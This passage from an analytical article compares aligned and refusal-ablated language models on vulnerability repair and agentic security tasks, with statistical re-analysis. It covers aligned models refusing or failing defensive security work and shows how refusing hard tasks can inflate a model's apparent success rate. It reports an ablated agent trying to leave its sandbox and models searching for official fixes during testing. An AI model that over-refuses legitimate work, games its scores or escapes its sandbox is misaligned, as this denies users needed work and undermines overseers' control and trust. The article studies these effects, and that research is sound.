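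The researchers did not test the security wordings in Python, C or C++, so the collapse in coverage that accounts for the Java result has been shown with only one model and one benchmark.

### The researchers' conclusions and the study's limits

Li and colleagues conclude that the disadvantage of alignment for defenders is "context-dependent rather than monotonic". The aligned version tends to do better on simple diagnosis under neutral wording, and the ablated version improves relative to it when requests use security language or call for work on the code itself. They recommend that evaluations jointly measure whether a model answers, whether the answer is right and whether it passes validation. They say the goal is not to weaken safeguards, but that safeguards should still let defenders use precise security language.

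The recommendation follows from the results, but the general pattern is less certain because it has exceptions in both directions. Qwen's ablated version was also better at classification under neutral wording, and Gemma's aligned version was better at repair in C and C++. Users of this Gemma model can first try describing the task as ordinary code review before looking for an ablated version.

The paper claims to be the first controlled study of vulnerability analysis to vary only the models' "safety state". That is too strong, and the paper itself says elsewhere that the comparison is not a perfectly isolated test of alignment. Third parties made the derivatives, and the researchers tested them as released. Zabihi and Pelaseyed (2026), in *Abliterated, but Better?*, warn that a derivative's label does not prove that it differs from the original only in refusal. The releases they tested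 had no consistent advantage.

All the models were also compressed by storing their numbers less precisely to save memory, which can change their answers. The tests ran without external safeguards such as input filters, so they do not cover what happened to users of Claude Fable 5, where separate classifiers intercepted requests. Only Gemma went through the repair funnel, and it had a single reply, with no chance to see a compiler error and correct it, so the results are weak evidence about agents.

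### PatchEval, a year later

Even the better version of Gemma fully repaired only 3% of its Java tasks. Other systems have done better on *PatchEval*, for which Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 publicly reported vulnerabilities in Go, JavaScript and Python and built runnable environments for 230 of them. They got a public proof-of-vulnerability test working within two hours for 192 of the 230, and wrote their own tests for the other 38.

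In November 2025, the best of 13 systems was SWE-agent, a software-repair agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, which repaired 53 of the 230 flaws (23%). Its patches blocked the flaw in 61 cases, but 8 of those patches then failed the functional tests.

Gemini 2.5 Pro without an agent repaired 52 vulnerabilities. When Wei and colleagues showed it the error messages from each failed attempt and let it try again, the number rose to 134 after ten rounds. The messages came from the same tests that decided the score, so the 134 successes mainly show that the model could pass tests after seeing their results.

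By October 2026, agents were doing better than that without seeing the tests that decided their score. In *EviRepair*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three agent systems a description of each flaw and up to five hours to repair it. The agents could run code but had no network access. The researchers' own system, EviRepair, divides the work among several agents. Some trace how an attacker's input reaches the flaw, write a program that reproduces the flaw, and list what the patch must block and must leave alone. A reviewing agent checks this evidence before another agent writes the patch, and a second reviewer checks the patch.

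| Model | Codex | OpenCode | EviRepair |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 180 of 230 (78%) | 202 (88%) | 205 (89%) |
| GLM-5.2 | 155 (67%) | 140 (61%) | 168 (73%) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 148 (64%) | 154 (67%) | 173 (75%) |

Qwen3.8-27B is the most useful comparison because it is slightly smaller than the 31-billion-parameter Gemma model. It repaired 46 to 55 of the 70 Python tasks in PatchEval, depending on the agent system. Both versions of Gemma blocked the flaw in 6 of 71. Qwen3.8 is newer, but the bigger difference is probably that it could run the project and try again, like the agent in Vul4Py.

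The choice of agent system also changes the scores in the table by up to 12 percentage points with the same model. Le and colleagues found that even telling an agent how to build and test a project raised the share of C and C++ flaws it blocked by about 20%, though it made much less difference in Go and Rust, where builds are more uniform. The Gemma and EviRepair counts are therefore not directly comparable, even where the benchmark is the same.

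Tran, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *ExploreRepair*, made the task harder by withholding the description of the flaw, though they told the agents which function to look at. Their system repaired 71.6% of 169 PatchEval tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 39.6% with GPT-5.6-Luna. The setting is realistic for new vulnerabilities. Tran and colleagues cite a 2020 count in which only 4.1% of about 76,000 vulnerabilities had a public proof-of-vulnerability test within a year of disclosure.

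### What happens after the first exploit fails

A patch that succeeds on PatchEval is only plausible. Shi and colleagues say their results do not guarantee that a flaw is completely gone or that nothing else broke. *PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) used 213 C and C++ tasks to measure how much such a caveat can matter.

The researchers first checked whether a patch stopped the crash that the agent had seen. They then tried other inputs that triggered the same flaw, found by fuzzing, which automatically runs a program on many varied inputs. Finally, they checked that harmless inputs gave the same results as with a reference patch and that the project's tests still passed.

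| Agent and model | Tasks | Stops the original crash | Also stops related crashes | Also preserves behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 213 | 207 | 174 | 126 |
| OpenHands, GPT-5.6 Sol | 213 | 209 | 173 | 124 |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 213 | 208 | 161 | 121 |

Most of Gemma's attempts failed before the program compiled. For these agents, at most 3% of attempts failed before stopping the original crash, and about 40% failed afterwards. An evaluation that measured only coverage and compilation would miss almost all of these agents' failures.

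One of the team's examples comes from the programming language mruby. The program crashed while running a script because the compiler had packed a function's arguments wrongly. The agent added a check where the crash occurred, which stopped that crash but didn't fix the compiler. Similar calls could still crash elsewhere, and others would silently use the wrong values.

Shen and colleagues deliberately chose tasks in which the human fix lies outside the functions named in the crash report, so the final rates of 57–59% are probably lower than these agents would achieve on ordinary flaws. The last check is also strict. It compares the program's output with that of one particular repair, so it could reject a patch that handles an input differently but acceptably.

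### Six recent vulnerabilities

1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports much worse results for strong models. 1Password sells security software and used the study to launch a research unit, so it had a commercial interest in a striking result. But it has released all the patches and the software that produced them.

In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 patch six serious flaws, including one in Google Chrome and one in the Linux kernel known as Copy Fail. They chose flaws disclosed between March and May 2026, hoping that the models had not seen the fixes in training. Each flaw had a complicated official fix. They used the models under the access programmes that OpenAI and Anthropic run for security work. Each model wrote 540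 patches per flaw, with nine prompts and three ways of working, from a single reply to free exploration of the code. The team discarded 400 of the 6,480 attempts because the model had looked for the official fix.

Of the remaining 6,080 patches, 26.0% fixed the flaw cleanly. Another 20.1% fixed it but changed how the program behaved, for example by rejecting valid input. The other 53.9% left the flaw in place, introduced a new one, or both. None of these failures was a refusal, since every attempt counted here produced a patch.

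Some prompts deliberately gave incorrect guidance to imitate a developer who has misunderstood the problem. The share of clean fixes was 31% with correct guidance and 15% with incorrect guidance. More than a third of the patches that fixed the flaw were fragile because they blocked the known route to a dangerous operation but left the operation itself in place. Hoodlet told eSecurityPlanet, in *1Password Finds AI Security Patches Fail More Than Half the Time*, that "generating a patch isn’t the same as fixing a vulnerability".

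The grading is the weakest part of the study. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the patches, including each other's. flyingpenguin's *Disinformation Pushed by 1Password*, a hostile blog post, highlights figures from late in the paper: the automatic grades matched the researchers' judgement only 65.9% of the time, and the graders noticed 24 of the 248 Copy Fail patches that reintroduced a known kernel bug.

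The critic's examples suggest that the grading was too lenient. If the graders counted all 224 missed patches as clean fixes, removing them would lower the overall rate from 26% to about 22%. However, 1Password says feedback it received after publication suggested that its limits on cost and tools may have reduced the agents' performance. Six flaws chosen for their difficulty also cannot represent vulnerabilities in general, and the results varied widely among them.

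The study also has no human baseline, so it is unclear whether programmers would have done better than 26% on the same flaws. They might also have found them difficult. According to flyingpenguin, the kernel maintainers' first fix for Copy Fail contained the bug that those 248 patches reintroduced, and the graders had been using that fix as the correct answer.

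## What the repair counts show when they are re-analysed

The ablated Gemma produced six full repairs in 177 Java attempts, and the aligned Gemma produced two in the same number. The aligned version may have done worse because it gave fewer answers or because its answers were worse. With only eight successes between them, the gap could also be due to chance. *Beyond Refusal* reports counts at each gate but no conditional pass rates or significance tests, so the rates, tests and ranges below are new calculations from its counts.

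### Splitting the threefold gap

The percentages in this table are conditional pass rates, and the last column divides the ablated version's rate by the aligned version's.

| Gate | Aligned | Ablated | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable answer | 53 of 177 (30%) | 120 of 177 (68%) | 2.26 |
| Applied | 44 of 53 (83%) | 115 of 120 (96%) | 1.15 |
| Compiled | 16 of 44 (36%) | 58 of 115 (50%) | 1.39 |
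| Blocks the flaw | 3 of 16 (19%) | 12 of 58 (21%) | 1.10 |
| Fully valid | 2 of 3 (67%) | 6 of 12 (50%) | 0.75 |

The five ratios multiply to 3, the size of the final gap. Coverage contributes a factor of 2.26, and the four later gates together contribute 1.32:

$$\frac{6}{2} = \frac{120}{53} \times \frac{6/120}{2/53} \approx 2.26 \times 1.32$$

Coverage therefore accounts for most of the gap. If the aligned version had given 120 usable answers at its existing repair rate per answer, it would have made about 4.5 full repairs instead of 2. If it had given the same 53 usable answers but matched the ablated version's repair rate, it would have made about 2.7.

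The two factors call for different work. A developer with a coverage problem can look into the refusals and malformed answers without working on the model's programming ability. If the problem lay in the later gates, reducing refusals would mostly produce more broken patches, and the developer would need to check whether safety training had made the model a worse programmer.

The evidence for a problem at the later gates is very weak. A rough 95% range for the factor of 1.32 is 0.3 to 6, so the aligned version's usable answers could easily be better. The range for coverage is much narrower, from 1.8 to 2.9. Both ranges are calculated as if the 177 attempts were independent, which they are not.

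The 1.32 also combines two opposite results. Under neutral wording, the aligned version repaired 2 flaws in 32 usable answers (6.3%) and the ablated version repaired 1 in 40 (2.5%). Under the two security wordings, the aligned version repaired none in 21 usable answers and the ablated version repaired 5 in 80 (6.3%).

The aligned version's zero comes from only 21 answers. If each had the same 6.3% chance of success as under neutral wording, all 21 would still fail about a quarter of the time. The counts are therefore not good evidence that security language made the aligned version's patches worse as well as rarer. If the aligned version had repaired two flaws under every wording, as it did under the neutral one, it would have matched the ablated version's total of six.

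Refusals are a smaller obstacle to a useful repair tool than failures at later gates. Of the ablated version's 120 usable answers, 114 failed at a later gate. If it had given usable answers in all 177 cases and succeeded at the same rate, it would have produced only about nine full repairs. The most common later failures were patches that did not compile (57) and patches that compiled but did not stop the exploit (46), so access to a compiler and the tests would probably help it more than a further reduction in refusals.

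### How much eight repairs can prove

Fisher's exact test gives a probability (the p-value) of about 0.28 that eight repairs, divided at random between two groups of 177 attempts, would split at least as unevenly as six and two. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05 before they treat a difference as more than luck.

With the two security wordings combined, the ablated version repaired five flaws in 118 attempts and the aligned version repaired none, which gives a p-value of about 0.06. This is closer to the usual threshold, but it comes from the part of the data with the largest difference. Picking a subset after seeing the results makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance.

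The true ratio between the two versions' success rates could plausibly be anywhere from 0.6 to 15, so a high p-value does not show that they are equally good, either.

Fisher's test also assumes that every attempt is independent, but the 177 attempts cover only 59 flaws, each with three wordings. A flaw that needs a one-line fix is likely to be easier than one spread over several files, whichever wording is used. The models also always chose the most probable next piece of text, so only the wording varied between a model's three attempts at a flaw.

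Tasks can differ greatly in difficulty. In *DynamicMCPBench*, Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) had 24 models attempt 750 tasks involving outside software tools. A task counted as solved only if the model succeeded three times out of three. The best model solved 51% of the tasks and the worst 7%, but 31% of the tasks went unsolved by all 24. If the models' successes had been independent, their individual scores imply that fewer than one task would have gone unsolved. Some of the unsolved tasks may have been faulty rather than hard. Kamiński's team found 104 tasks whose reference solutions did not consistently reproduce the required results, and these were 4.3 times as likely as the others to go unsolved by every model.

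If the wording of the Java requests made no difference, the 177 attempts would provide only as much evidence as 59. The wording clearly did affect the aligned version's coverage, so the effective number of attempts is between 59 and 177. Even with 59 attempts per version, the gap in coverage would be about four times its standard error and the gap in the share of all attempts that compiled would be about three times its standard error, so both gaps are very unlikely to be due to chance.

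The final counts need a paired test, because both versions tried to repair the same flaws. McNemar's test, the usual choice, uses only the flaws that one version repaired and the other did not. If the versions were equally good, each of these flaws would be equally likely to have been repaired by either version.

This test needs the result for each flaw, and *Beyond Refusal* gives only totals, but those totals leave just three possible p-values. Each flaw appears twice under the security wordings, so the ablated version's five repairs there must involve three, four or five different flaws. The aligned version repaired none of them, so the ablated version did better on every flaw where the two differed. The p-value is 0.25 for three flaws, 0.13 for four and 0.06 for five.

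If a flaw counts as repaired when a version succeeded under any of the three wordings, the p-value could be anywhere from 0.13 to 0.69. It depends on how many flaws the ablated version's six repairs cover and whether they include the two that the aligned version repaired. All of these values are above 0.05. A p-value below 0.05 would require at least six flaws that only one version repaired, even if it was the same version every time.

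Settling the question would take much more data. A study would need roughly 350 to 700 flaws to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap as large as the one between 2 and 6 in 177, depending on how often the two versions repair the same flaws. Vul4J, the source of the Java tasks, contains only 79 flaws.

### A better score from refusing hard tasks

Survivor selection can also bias conditional rates, even in a larger sample, because two systems may pass the first stage on different tasks.

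Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Two equally skilled systems each solve 60% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard tasks they attempt. One attempts every task, while the other refuses 40 of the hard ones.

| | Attempts everything | Refuses 40 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks solved | 30 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Hard tasks solved | 10 of 50 | 2 of 10 |
| Success among answers | 40 of 100 (40%) | 32 of 60 (53%) |
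| End-to-end success | 40 of 100 (40%) | 32 of 100 (32%) |

The second system's success rate on the tasks it answers is 13 percentage points higher, although it is no more skilled and completes eight fewer tasks. A company that compared only the quality of answers would buy the less useful system. If the second system refused 40 easy tasks instead, it would solve 16 of the 60 tasks it answered, or 27%, and would look worse than it is.

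Some of the selection is visible in the Java counts, where neutral wording produced 60% of the aligned version's usable answers but only a third of the ablated version's. This difference in wording does not explain why the ablated version's usable answers compiled more often, because they did so under both neutral wording (48%, against 34% for the aligned version) and the security wordings (49% against 24%). The aligned version may have answered on harder flaws, which could still explain some of the gap.

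### Patients who die before the measurement

Medical statisticians face the same problem when some patients in a trial die before doctors can measure the result. Rubin (2006), in *Causal Inference Through Potential Outcomes and Principal Stratification*, illustrates it with an invented drug trial that measures quality of life after two years. The patients fall into four groups.

| Patients | Share | Average quality of life with the drug | Without the drug |
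|---|---|---|---|
| Live either way | 20% | 900 | 700 |
| Live only with the drug | 40% | 600 | dead |
| Live only without the drug | 20% | dead | 800 |
| Die either way | 20% | dead | dead |

The drug improves quality of life by 200 points in the first group, the only patients who survive with or without it. Survivors who took the drug average only 700, because two thirds of them come from the second group, who are in poor health. Survivors who did not take it average 750, so a researcher who compared the survivors would conclude that the drug saves lives but makes life slightly worse.

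The comparison fails because the drug changed who survived. Random assignment makes the two halves of the trial alike at the start, but the survivors in each half can still differ. Rubin's remedy is principal stratification, which he and Frangakis set out in 2002. It groups patients by what would happen both with and without the treatment, instead of by what did happen. The treatment cannot move a patient between these groups, so a comparison within a group is fair. The treatment's effect on quality of life is well defined only in the group that would live either way.

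The same grouping works for repair requests, with an unusable answer in place of death. Some requests get a usable answer from both versions of a model, some from only one, and some from neither. Only the first group allows a comparison of answer quality.

Doctors rarely know which group a patient belongs to, because they see each patient only with the drug or only without it. Rubin shows that information recorded before treatment can help a lot. In his example, the groups start the trial at different levels of health, so a researcher who knows those levels can recover the true effect of 200. For repair, the equivalent would be a measure of each flaw's difficulty that does not depend on either model, such as the size of the human fix.

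### The school-transition debate

Sociologists have long argued about a funnel in education. In 1980 Robert Mare introduced a way to study schooling as a series of transitions, such as finishing high school and then completing college. *Another Look at the Stratification of Educational Transitions* explains that he analysed each transition using only the people who had completed the one before, so he was measuring how family background affects conditional pass rates.

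Researchers who used this method kept finding that family background mattered less at later transitions. Lucas (2001), in *Effectively Maintained Inequality*, calls the pattern nearly universal. A natural explanation is that students depend less on their parents as they grow older.

Cameron and Heckman (1998), in *Life Cycle Schooling and Dynamic Selection Bias*, objected that this explanation rests on arbitrary assumptions about statistical distributions. They offered a different model of how people choose to stay in school, which accounts for the same data with fewer parameters.

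Selection could produce the pattern even if family background mattered equally at every stage. A student from a poor family who finishes high school has often needed unusual ability or determination, while a student from a rich family may have needed neither. The poorer students who finish are therefore a more select group, and they go on to college at a rate closer to that of the richer students, so the effect of family background seems to have shrunk.

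In *Selection Bias in Educational Transition Models*, Holm and Jæger (2008) examined this possibility with data from the United States, the United Kingdom, Denmark and the Netherlands. When they ignored selection, the effects of parents' education and income fell between the first and second transitions in every country except the United States. They then pooled data on 9,552 people from the first three countries and used a model in which unmeasured traits such as motivation could affect both transitions. In that model, the effect of family background was largely constant.

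This result is suggestive but far from conclusive. The model assumes a particular distribution for the unmeasured traits, and Holm and Jæger could not reliably estimate how strongly those traits linked the two transitions without using differences in pass rates between countries. They also describe an opposite distortion. The students who remain are more alike in their unmeasured traits, which makes the effect of family background look larger in this kind of model.

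*Waning Coefficients?* reports a reanalysis of the 1973 American survey that Mare used. After corrections for both distortions, the decline disappeared for the father's social status and the mother's years of schooling.

*Values and limitations of statistical models* (2011) points out that every statistical solution requires either more data or more assumptions. The alternative is to keep the simple model and treat its results as a description. The Java rates are good enough for that. 36% of the aligned version's applied patches compiled, and a developer can use that figure to decide what to work on. The figure becomes misleading when someone compares it with the ablated version's 50% and concludes that one version writes better code.

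### Comparing systems that drop different tasks

The simplest remedy is to divide every count by the total number of attempts. In the invented benchmark, this gives 40% and 32%, the right figures for a user whose work has the same mix of easy and hard tasks. These figures do not show that the two systems are equally skilled, or that the weaker one would perform as well as the stronger one if it stopped refusing.

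A common denominator also counts a refusal the same as a failed patch. Rubin objects to giving dead patients a quality of life of zero because this mixes a value judgement with the facts. Zero is easier to defend for a refused repair, since the flaw remains in the program just as it does after a failed patch. But a refusal takes up only a few seconds of the user's time, while a bad patch that looks good can take hours to review or leave a team believing that the flaw is gone. A team with few reviewers might reasonably prefer the system that refuses more.

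An evaluator can compare the systems' skill by using only the tasks that both answered. In the invented benchmark, each system solved an average of 32 of the 60 tasks that both answered, so the apparent 13-point advantage disappears.

An evaluator of AI systems can give every task to both systems and see which ones each answers. If the answers vary between runs, the evaluator should run each task several times, because a single refusal may be chance. Medical researchers can seldom make the same comparison for a patient. *Using the ICH estimand framework to improve the interpretation of treatment effects*, a 2025 guide for trials of online therapies, notes that nobody can observe whether a person would complete both treatments. Researchers therefore have to rely on assumptions they cannot test.

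On the neutral repair tasks in Python, C and C++, the aligned version gave more usable answers than the ablated version, so the ablated version does not answer every request that the aligned version answers. This rules out applying a common assumption in medicine to these models. *Uncovering treatment effect heterogeneity in pragmatic gerontology trials* assumes that the treatment never causes a death, so anyone who survived without it would also have survived with it. Here, ablation corresponds to the treatment and answering a request corresponds to survival.

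Comparing the two versions only on requests where both gave usable answers can leave very little data. Based on the published Java totals, there were between 13 and 53 such requests out of 177. The minimum comes entirely from the 59 neutrally worded requests, where one version gave 32 usable answers and the other gave 40, so both must have given usable answers to at least 13. In Python, where both versions answered most requests, the overlap is between 58 and 61 out of 71.

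The common tasks may also be the wrong ones for the decision. *Causal inference with recurrent and competing events* warns that when few people would survive under either treatment, it is unclear how useful that group is for making decisions. This problem is worse for refusal training because the common tasks exclude every request that the aligned version refused. Evaluators can use the common tasks to check whether the aligned version's answers are as good as the ablated version's, but a developer who wants to know how much the refusals hinder defenders has to look at the tasks outside this set. Evaluators can also avoid selection by testing each stage from the same correct input, though a system may never produce such an input on its own.

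An evaluator who cannot see how the missing attempts would have gone can still calculate the best and worst cases. Holm and Jæger do this with a method from the economist Charles Manski. They calculate the lower bound by assuming that every student who dropped out at the first transition would have failed the second, and the upper bound by assuming that all of them would have passed. The distance between the bounds equals the share who dropped out. About 85% of the Americans in their data made the first transition, so the bounds are about 15 points apart. Only about 26% of the Danes did, so their bounds are about 74 points apart.

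Here are the same bounds for the two Gemma versions, showing the share of all requests each might have fully repaired if it had always given a usable answer.

| Tasks | Version | Coverage | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Java, all wordings | Aligned | 30% | 1% | 71% |
| Java, all wordings | Ablated | 68% | 3% | 36% |
| Python, neutral wording | Aligned | 96% | 8% | 13% |
| Python, neutral wording | Ablated | 86% | 7% | 21% |

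The Python bounds are narrow enough to rule out a high success rate for either version. The Java bounds are so wide that they give almost no evidence about which version is better at repair.

An extra assumption can narrow the bounds, but it can also exclude the true effect. In Rubin's invented trial, the bounds run from −200 to 200 without any assumption, and from −150 to 0 if a researcher assumes that the drug never kills anyone. The true effect is 200, which is outside the narrower bounds. The assumption is false because a fifth of the patients live only without the drug.

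If the requests that the aligned Gemma gave no usable answer to were no easier than the others, its success rate on them would be at most 3.8%, the rate among its usable answers. With a usable answer to every request, it would then have made between two and seven full repairs. The ablated version made six, which is within that range. The upper limit of seven is uncertain because the 3.8% is based on only two successes.

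## Security agents that did not refuse and still failed

Gemma's repair counts come from single replies. An agent takes many small steps after it accepts a job, and it could skip the steps that resemble an attack without ever refusing. David and Gervais (2026), in *Measuring Safety Alignment Effects in Autonomous Security Agents*, looked for this kind of failure in four pairs of models, each an aligned model and its refusal-ablated derivative. In one pair, the ablated model succeeded 21 times as often as the aligned one, although neither refused anything.

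### Thirty tasks with planted flaws

David and Gervais wrote 30 small defensive tasks, six of each kind in the table below. Each task gave the agent code with a known flaw, inside a sandbox (an isolated environment where it could read files and run commands). Automatic checks determined whether a run succeeded, regardless of what the agent claimed.

| Task | What the agent had to produce |
|---|---|
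| Find the flaw | The correct location and type of flaw |
| Decide whether an attacker could reach it | Evidence for the correct answer |
| Show that the flaw can be triggered | Evidence of the trigger, without details that would help an attacker elsewhere |
| Verify a patch | A run in which the patched program blocks the trigger, and the change responsible |
| Write a security report | The impact, the evidence and the remedy, without reusable attack details |

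The four pairs came from two sizes of Gemma 4 (31 and 26 billion parameters) and two much smaller models from 2024, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each of the eight versions attempted every task five times, for 150 runs per version and 1,200 in total. The other 300 of the study's 1,500 security runs tested prompt changes on the larger aligned Gemma.

David and Gervais also gave each run an evidence score out of five. An agent earned one point each for opening the expected file, naming that file, naming the right function or other symbol, naming the type of problem, and citing evidence from the local code. A program awarded the points by searching for expected words, so a report that named the right function only to rule it out would earn the same point as one that identified it as the problem.

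Every failed run received one main label from a list of 14, such as refusal, tool failure or failure to locate the flaw. Using one label per run makes the totals add up, but it leaves out any other faults in the run. Two language-model reviewers relabelled 120 of the Gemma runs without seeing which version had produced them. Their main labels matched each other in 73% of the runs, but one reviewer matched the original label in only 37% and the other in 47%. They always agreed on whether the agent had refused, so the refusal counts are much more reliable than the counts of other failures.

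### A large gap with no refusals

The aligned version of the larger Gemma succeeded in 1 of 150 runs (0.7%), and the ablated version succeeded in 21 of 150 (14.0%). Taken alone, this result suggests that safety training made the model almost useless to defenders.

Neither version refused or held back an action in any of these runs. Google had aimed for few false alarms, and Google DeepMind's model card *Gemma 4 31B* describes unjustified refusals as low. A funnel that began with coverage would have shown that refusals did not explain the gap.

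Telling the aligned version that the work was local, authorized and defensive did not help: it succeeded in none of 150 runs. Three other wordings, tried on a subset of ten tasks, also produced no successes. This is only weak evidence that the model was not holding back without saying so, because mentioning authorization made models more likely to refuse in the student competition.

The aligned agent's evidence score averaged 3.27 points and the ablated agent's averaged 3.91, mainly because the ablated agent named the right symbol in 81% of runs, compared with 41% for the aligned agent. In one task, the aligned agent opened the right file and wrote a plausible report, but it blamed `read_user_file` when the flaw was in `open_user_file`. The ablated agent named the correct function and explained how that function built an unsafe file path.

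Naming the wrong function explains only part of the gap. The aligned version named the right symbol in about 61 runs but succeeded only once, so nearly all of those runs failed another part of the check.

An agent can also earn a high evidence score without completing the task. In one trigger task, the ablated agent named the right file and function in a well-supported report but never supplied the required working check. Neither Gemma version, at either size, succeeded in any of its 30 runs on trigger tasks or its 30 runs on patch verification. These tasks come closest to confirming a real repair, and ablation made no difference to the success rate on them.

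The gap on the other tasks is probably not due to chance, but it is less certain than it would be with 150 independent runs. McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.00001 if every run counts separately. When David and Gervais grouped the five runs of each task, the p-value rose to 0.024.

### Four conditions for blaming safety training

David and Gervais required four conditions to hold before they would attribute a gap to an effect of safety training on security work:

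1. The ablated version succeeds more often on the same tasks.
2. The aligned version refuses or holds back more often, or its failure labels show more omissions specific to security.
3. The losses occur in steps that security work requires, and not only in general planning or tool use.
4. Ordinary coding tasks do not show a comparable gap.

The last condition was checked with 800 control runs on 20 coding tasks unrelated to security. Twelve tasks covered everyday problems such as a wrong branch condition or a parsing error, and eight were short repair exercises modelled on standard coding benchmarks. The agents used the same harness as before. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

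| Model | Version | Security tasks | Everyday coding | Standard exercises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | Aligned | 1 of 150 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemma 4 31B | Ablated | 21 of 150 | 24 of 60 | 15 of 40 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Aligned | 0 of 150 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| Gemma 4 26B | Ablated | 16 of 150 | 31 of 60 | 10 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Aligned | 8 of 150 | 0 of 60 | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | Ablated | 3 of 150 | 0 of 60 | 1 of 40 |
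| Llama 3.1 8B | Aligned | 5 of 150 | 1 of 60 | 0 of 40 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Ablated | 0 of 150 | 0 of 60 | 0 of 40 |

Both Gemma pairs fail the condition on ordinary coding. For the larger pair, the gap between the two versions is 40 percentage points on ordinary coding and 13 on security, so whatever held the aligned version back also affected work that no safety policy would restrict.

This is the only condition that David and Gervais say the Gemma pairs fail, but the evidence that the larger pair meets the condition on refusals is also weak. That pair had no refusals or suppressed actions, so it could meet the condition only through labels for security-specific omissions, and the reviewers often disagreed with the original labels.

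The gap between the two versions on the control tasks comes from only a few tasks. On the eight standard exercises, the grouped p-value is 0.25, which implies that all 15 of the ablated version's successes came from three exercises, each solved in all five attempts. Its 24 successes on everyday coding must come from at least five other tasks. The aligned version solved none of the 20 tasks, so the two sets combined give a p-value of at most 0.008.

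The Qwen and Llama pairs do not meet the condition on success, because their aligned versions did slightly better on security. With so few successes, either difference could be chance (the p-values are 0.18 and 0.06, counting every run separately). The ablated Llama was labeled as failing on tool use in 124 of 150 runs, compared with 35 for the aligned version, and its evidence score averaged 0.21, compared with 2.80. The change meant to reduce refusals may also have damaged the model's ability to follow the tool format.

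Refusing less can bring its own risks. The ablated version of the smaller Gemma took an unsafe action, such as trying to leave the sandbox, in about 8 of its 150 runs, while the aligned version took none. A team considering the ablated version would have to weigh those runs against its 16 successes.

### What a control can and cannot rule out

Medical researchers use a similar check, called a negative control outcome. They pick an outcome that a treatment could not plausibly affect and compare treated and untreated patients on it. Any difference must come from bias in the study, according to *Detection bias and the role of negative control outcomes*. But the difference does not show which bias caused it, and several biases can cancel out and leave no difference, as *Negative controls* cautions.

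Ordinary coding is an imperfect negative control for safety training, because the training could plausibly make a model worse at all programming. The gap would then appear on both security and ordinary coding tasks, and anyone applying the four conditions would wrongly conclude that safety training had not caused it. The conditions test only whether a loss is specific to security work. A general loss would matter to defenders too, but making the model less wary of security language would not fix it.

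The aligned versions of Gemma solved none of their 200 control runs, so they would probably have failed most of the security tasks even if safety training had no effect on security work. A drop in performance specific to security work can be detected only in a model that can do comparable work without the security content. The study therefore can't show whether safety training caused such a drop in Gemma.

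Gemma's score of zero also probably reflects the set-up rather than the model's ability. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4* reports 80.0% for the aligned 31B model on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, and 86.4% on a test of tool use in retail customer service. In *Beyond Refusal*, the aligned Gemma repaired a few real flaws without any tools. A model with those results should diagnose a wrong branch condition at least occasionally.

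Several explanations are possible, but nobody has tested them. Google obtained its scores with the model's "thinking" mode, which makes it reason before it answers and which users have to switch on. Third parties had also compressed the models, and the two versions of the smaller Gemma came from different suppliers. The Decoder's *Gemma 4 gets a stealth update that fixes tool calling bugs* reports that Google also corrected answers that broke off early, and that the 31B model gained up to 10.1 points on tests of agents. Those bugs may not have affected David and Gervais's results, because their harness used its own format for commands.

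### The harness as a hidden gate

That format was itself an obstacle, because the original harness accepted only commands in a specified form of JSON, a common text format for structured data. In early trials, the official Gemma repeatedly requested the same list of files or sent commands that the harness could not read.

David and Gervais therefore built a more tolerant harness. It put the list of files in the prompt, and if an agent repeated a request for the list, the harness opened the first relevant source file instead. It also corrected two common formatting mistakes in how agents saved their answers. They used this harness for all the main runs and compared it with the strict one by running the larger Gemma on ten security tasks.

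| Harness | Version | Runs | Failed on tool use | Succeeded | Average evidence score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | Aligned | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Strict | Ablated | 50 | 1 | 5 | 3.84 |
| Tolerant | Aligned | 50 | 0 | 0 | 3.36 |
| Tolerant | Ablated | 50 | 0 | 10 | 4.42 |

The aligned version scored 0 out of 50 because the strict format, which had nothing to do with security, stopped it when it had hardly begun the task. A developer who saw only the score would miss this and might conclude that the model could not analyse vulnerabilities or had refused to.

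Removing the gate recovered no successes, because all 50 runs got further but failed later. A funnel for the strict harness would have placed all 50 losses at tool use, and a developer might have expected a more forgiving format to turn many of them into successes. The number of attempts lost at a gate is only an upper limit on how many successes a developer could gain by fixing it.

The tolerant harness also did some of the agents' work. When it opened a file for an agent, the agent could gain a point on the evidence score, so part of the aligned version's rise from 0.20 to 3.36 may be due to the harness. The ablated version's successes doubled even though it had failed on tool use only once before. The list of files may have helped it find the flaw, or the doubling could be chance, since there were only ten tasks.

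The strict harness stopped one version in every run and the other in only one run, so the failure came from the combination of model and harness. Other failures occur with a particular harness regardless of the model. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks and found that each harness had its own pattern of failures, which appeared with both models. An evaluator who tests only one combination can't tell whether a failure comes from the harness alone or from its combination with the model.

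### Runs that end badly and runs that deliver nothing

In a larger study, *When Agents Fail*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested four models, each with the same four harnesses, and measured how often a run reached a "valid completion". To count, a run had to end normally and produce output that the evaluator could grade, whether or not the output was correct.

One of the six benchmarks consists of the 45 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that would take an experienced developer at least an hour. Each combination attempted every task four times, for 180 runs. For this benchmark, a valid result is a non-empty patch that applies. Some of the results follow, with counts calculated from the published percentages.

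| Model | Harness | Runs | Valid completions | Issues resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
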